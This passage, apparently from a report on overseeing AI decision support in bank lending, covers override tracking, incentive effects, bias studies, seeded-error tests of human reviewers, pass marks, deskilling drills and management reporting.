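Suppose the same lender made 200 high-side overrides. It has no default rate for them because it never lent to these applicants. If the model predicted that 4% would default and the officers thought 12% would, the lender cannot tell from the log which estimate was right.

Model developers often fill the gap with reject inference, which uses assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed. The usual assumptions can't settle this question. A developer who assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as accepted ones with the same score has already assumed that the officers' reasons for refusing them added nothing to the score's prediction.

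Lending to some of them gives better evidence. According to BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, some large lenders briefly approved every applicant, giving low limits to those they would normally have refused. FICO suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of them and track the results. If the lender in the example approved 100 at random and 10 defaulted, the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 17%. That would rule out the model's 4% and be consistent with the officers' 12%.

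A bank should leave out applicants whom officers refused for suspected fraud or because they clearly could not afford the payments. Small limits reduce the harm to borrowers, but someone who can repay £2,000 may not be able to repay £20,000, so the results may overstate how well applicants for larger loans would repay.

### Pay that rewards speed or agreement

An officer who earns a bonus for each file she clears loses money by checking carefully. If she normally spends seven minutes on a file and takes an extra 20 minutes to trace the furniture maker's insurance payout, she misses out on the bonuses for almost three other files.

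Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied an American bank that began paying some loan officers according to how much they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. Defaults rose by 24% even though the approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper. Cao, Fisman and colleagues (2018), in *Target setting and Allocative Inefficiency in Lending*, found a similar problem at two Chinese banks with monthly targets. The targets raised daily lending by 95% in the last five days of the month, and loans from those days were over 16% more likely to go bad. Neither study involved AI advice, but an AI that recommends approval could make it easier for staff under such targets to justify a weak loan.

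Rewarding agreement with the AI has a more obvious flaw, since a reviewer can get a perfect score without opening a file. Rewarding overrides would encourage her to reject good advice. It is better to score her on files where the bank knows the right answer. Here are three reviewers who each check 100 AI outputs, 20 of them wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs accepted | Agreement with AI | Correct decisions | Average of the two rates |
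|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Rejects anything doubtful | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 42% | 58% | 70% |
| Checks the evidence | 14 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 82% | 90% | 82.5% |

A reviewer who accepts every AI output scores well on overall accuracy, because the AI is usually right. Averaging the share of AI errors she catches and the share of correct outputs she accepts removes that advantage. A bank that loses more from missed errors than from unnecessary rejections can give the first share more weight.

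Twenty errors are too few to rank individuals, so these scores are better suited to coaching and team bonuses than to individual bonuses. Loan defaults can supplement the scores, but when the Zhejiang lender began rewarding low default rates in July 2024, some losses linked to officers' judgement shrank and others grew.

### Workload at a Chinese bank

Officers with too little time may also divide it unevenly among applications. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 145,982 retail loan applications that 92 officers handled at the headquarters of a large Chinese bank in 2013 and 2014. An application had a form of 10 or 20 pages, a credit report of about 10 pages and sometimes hundreds of pages of supporting documents, but the median review took 18 minutes.

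An algorithm assigned the applications, and some officers had far more work than others on a given day. Huang and colleagues compared officers' decisions on quiet and busy days. They used the number of applications assigned to each officer to separate the effect of a heavy workload from that of choosing to work fast. They also grouped applicants by social status, based on whether they were local residents and whether they had public-sector jobs.

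Review time fell by 38% for higher-status applicants and 53% for lower-status ones between the least busy tenth of the sample and the busiest. The approval rate for lower-status applicants fell by 45% relative to its average, while the rate for higher-status applicants hardly changed.

In the researchers' account, an officer can approve on first impressions, refuse on first impressions or read further. Reading further is worth the effort only if it might change her mind, and when time is short, fewer files seem worth reading. This can be a sensible use of limited time, but it means a qualified migrant worker's chance of a loan depends partly on how busy the officer is that day.

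The bank's officers had no AI advice. Huang and colleagues also could not see which borrowers later defaulted, so the study does not show how many of the rushed decisions were wrong. An AI recommendation could plausibly work like the status labels, with busy officers reading only the files the tool marks as doubtful. A bank can test for this by comparing review times on busy and quiet days, separately for cases where the AI recommended approval and cases where it recommended refusal.

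Campbell and colleagues found that officers at the American credit union made worse use of soft information on busy days and before weekends. Longer service at the credit union reduced the effect of distraction, but not the problems linked to a previous career in sales or to male officers lending to male borrowers. Experience may therefore help staff cope with pressure without removing their other biases.

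### Feedback and performance pay in Egypt

*Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?* (Jung, 2025) tested two remedies for gender bias on 720 loan officers from 29 Egyptian microfinance lenders. Each officer judged ten past applications whose outcomes Jung knew. The same application had a man's name for some officers and a woman's for others. Officers earned money for approving loans that borrowers had repaid and refusing loans that had defaulted, and lost money for mistakes.

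Without a remedy, officers approved 75.2% of applications with men's names and 70.8% of those with women's. The gap was 9.7 percentage points for loans that had defaulted. For loans that borrowers had repaid, it was only about 1 point, which could be chance. Officers therefore showed bias mostly by being lenient toward weak male applicants.

Jung gave one group feedback from a test of unconscious associations between men and careers. A second group had double the rewards and penalties, and a third had both:

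| | Change in the gender gap | Change in accuracy, men's names | Change in accuracy, women's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | −3.9 points | +2.1 | −0.4 |
| Double performance pay | **−6.6 points** | +3.6 | −2.1 |
| Both | −4.8 points | **+4.2** | −0.1 |

Only the figures in bold are significant at the usual 5% level. Jung concludes that higher performance pay closed the gap and that feedback alone does not appear effective. However, the difference between their effects could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that higher pay helps than that it works better than feedback. Doubling the pay also didn't make officers much more accurate overall.

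In the second round, Jung gave 480 of the officers AI recommendations on ten new loans, set so that eight were right and two wrongly favoured approving loans that had defaulted. A language model supplied reasons for each recommendation, and half of these officers could also ask it questions.

Officers without the AI made the right decision 55% of the time, compared with 64% for those who could only read its advice and 62% for those who could question it. The AI alone would have been right 80% of the time, so officers benefited from its advice but rejected much of the good advice it gave.

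The ability to ask questions also allowed bias. Officers with the chatbot followed its wrong approvals about 9 percentage points more often when the applicant had a man's name, while those who could only read the advice showed no significant difference. A bank that tests its reviewers should therefore compare the errors they catch across customer groups as well as count the total.

### How long bias training lasts

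Some evidence suggests that practice with feedback can reduce bias for at least a few months. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a training game or watch a video about biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias. The game reduced their bias scores by at least 31% immediately and at least 23% two to three months later. The video's effect was smaller but also lasted.

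Those scores came from questionnaires. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge later tested students with a business case that the students did not know was connected to their training (*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 2019). Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior answer that fitted their initial hypothesis.

Neither experiment tested bank staff reviewing AI advice, and three months is much shorter than the gap between annual training courses. A bank can measure how long the effect of its own training lasts by training half of its reviewers first, then comparing how many planted errors the two halves catch one, three and six months later. It would need about 350 planted errors for each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 70%. A small team would have to pool its results over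 several courses.

### Running a seeded-error test

EthicAI, a British company that sells AI assurance, objected in its response to the Financial Stability Board that the draft calls for effective oversight but gives no test for it. Firms can test oversight by seeding errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

The tester starts with closed files that experienced staff have checked, changes the AI's output in some of them, and mixes the files into the reviewers' ordinary work. The documents must contain enough evidence to reveal each error. The file of a sound borrower who later lost his business in a flood is unsuitable, because no reviewer could have foreseen the loss. The system must also stop test decisions from reaching customers or the accounts. The Financial Stability Board suggests assigning the monitoring of an AI tool to people who did not build it, and by the same principle,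 the people who plant the errors should not have built it either.

If reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. The total can hide a serious weakness:

| Seeded error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misread digit | 19 of 20 |
| Figure from the wrong year | 15 of 20 |
| One-off income counted as sales | 8 of 20 |

These reviewers would miss the furniture maker's insurance payout more than half the time. The test also needs unaltered files to measure how often reviewers reject correct outputs. If they reject 24 of 240, the rate is 10%.

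### Choosing a pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how much damage the bank can accept:

minimum detection rate = 1 − (missed errors the bank can accept / wrong outputs it expects)

If the AI produces 40 wrong limits a month and the bank can accept 16 of them reaching customers, reviewers must catch at least 60%. A result of 42 out of 60 looks like a pass, but the true rate could be 57%. The bank could use three outcomes instead:

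| Caught out of 60 | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 44 or more | Entirely above 60% | Pass |
| 29 to 43 | Includes 60% | Test more cases |
| 28 or fewer | Entirely below 60% | Fail |

With 240 seeded errors, the same 70% detection rate would have an interval of about 64% to 75% and would pass. The bank should decide in advance how far it will extend a test, because a team that keeps testing will eventually pass by chance.

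These intervals treat each case as independent. If only six people reviewed all 60 errors, one careless reviewer could account for ten of them, and the real uncertainty would be greater. Errors that could ruin a customer or break the law need their own, higher pass mark, so that catching misread digits can't make up for missing these more serious errors.

### After a failed test

The first job is to protect customers. If reviewers miss one-off income, the bank can stop showing the AI's recommended limit on files with unusually large receipts, or send those files to someone with accounting experience. For AI tools that perform poorly, the Financial Stability Board suggests measures including more human oversight or restricting the tool to lower-risk work, but more of the same review is unlikely to be enough when the reviewers have failed.

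Next, the bank should look for real cases of the same error. If the tool miscounted one-off income on 1% of the last 10,000 files and reviewers missed 60% of those errors, about 60 customers may have the wrong limit. A search for large single receipts would find many of them without reopening every file.

The remedy depends on why reviewers missed the error. If they never opened the bank statements, the cause may be the screen or the workload. If they opened the statements and did not recognise the payout as one-off income, they need accounting training. If they noticed the error and kept quiet, the bank should find out how the last person who overruled the tool was treated. The retest should use new files, since reviewers may remember the old ones.

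### When reviewers recognise the test

Staff can identify test files from old dates, missing phone numbers or their regular arrival on the last Friday of the month. They may also warn one another. The detection rate then measures how well staff perform when they know someone is checking.

Unaltered test files help to show whether reviewers recognise tests. These files contain no planted error to slow reviewers down, so if reviewers spend 12 minutes on them and 7 on similar live files, they have probably recognised the test. The bank can also ask reviewers afterwards which files they thought were tests, and check whether their answers are better than chance.

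A test that plants too many errors, for example in every fifth output, may make reviewers look more alert than they usually are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

If the bank plants errors in 1% of files, it needs 6,000 files to test officers on 60 errors. Twenty officers who each handle 60 files a day would review them in five working days. Five officers who each handle 12 a day would need 100 working days, so a bank with a small team may have to plant errors in a larger share of files or accept a less precise result.

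Airport security software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. A bank can likewise plant errors in files, tell staff that it does so without saying when, and give them the answers soon after each test. If it uses the first results to discipline people, they will have more reason to work out which files are tests than to improve their reviews.

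### Second readings and review times

Seeded tests contain only errors that somebody thought to plant. To find others, the bank can have a second person decide a random sample of live files without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. A third person then settles any disagreements.

Suppose the two reviewers disagree on 30 of 200 files. The third person finds that the first reviewer was wrong on 14, the second was wrong on 10, and both answers were defensible on 6. The first reviewer's known error rate is then 7%, lower than the 15% disagreement rate. The true error rate may be higher, because both reviewers could have made the same mistake on some of the other 170 files.

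Review times are easier to collect than results from seeded errors, and those results help the bank interpret the times. If reviewers catch 30% of seeded errors in files they finish within two minutes and 80% in similar files that take longer, the bank has good reason to reduce their workload.

### Exercises without the AI

Reviewers who rarely decide a case themselves may lose the skill they need to spot the AI's mistakes. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

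EthicAI recommends regular "AI-off" drills for important work, along with checks that staff have kept their skills. A firm can switch the tool off for an afternoon to test whether the team could keep serving customers during an outage, or have officers decide closed files without it to test whether their judgement has declined.

The second exercise needs a baseline, ideally from before the tool's launch. Suppose 20 officers each decide 20 files, and their accuracy falls from 75% before the launch to 68% a year later. The 95% confidence interval for that drop is about 1 to 13 percentage points, so the decline is probably real but could be small. The two sets of files must be equally difficult, and nobody should see the same file twice.

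Staff who joined after the launch have no results from before it. The bank can compare them with experienced colleagues instead, and might have them work without the AI's recommendations for their first few months. If they have never learned to assess a loan, a drill will reveal the problem but won't teach them much.

### Reports to management

Managers need enough detail to act on these results. Alongside "70% of errors caught", a report should give the confidence interval, the pass mark and the 12 cases in which reviewers missed one-off income. It should also show how often reviewers rejected correct outputs, how overridden loans performed for each override reason, and who must fix each problem and by when.

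The FDIC's manual tells examiners to verify that managers review override reports and that the bank tracks how overridden accounts perform. The 1997 bulletin recommended monthly or quarterly reports for large lenders, but noted that smaller ones might need 6 to 12 months to collect enough loans.

It also recommended a dated log of events that might affect lending, which many banks did not keep. For AI decision support, the log would include model updates, changes to the review screen, new bonus rules and well-publicised losses. If overrides jump after an update, a manager can check whether a large loss was also publicised that week before blaming the new model version.
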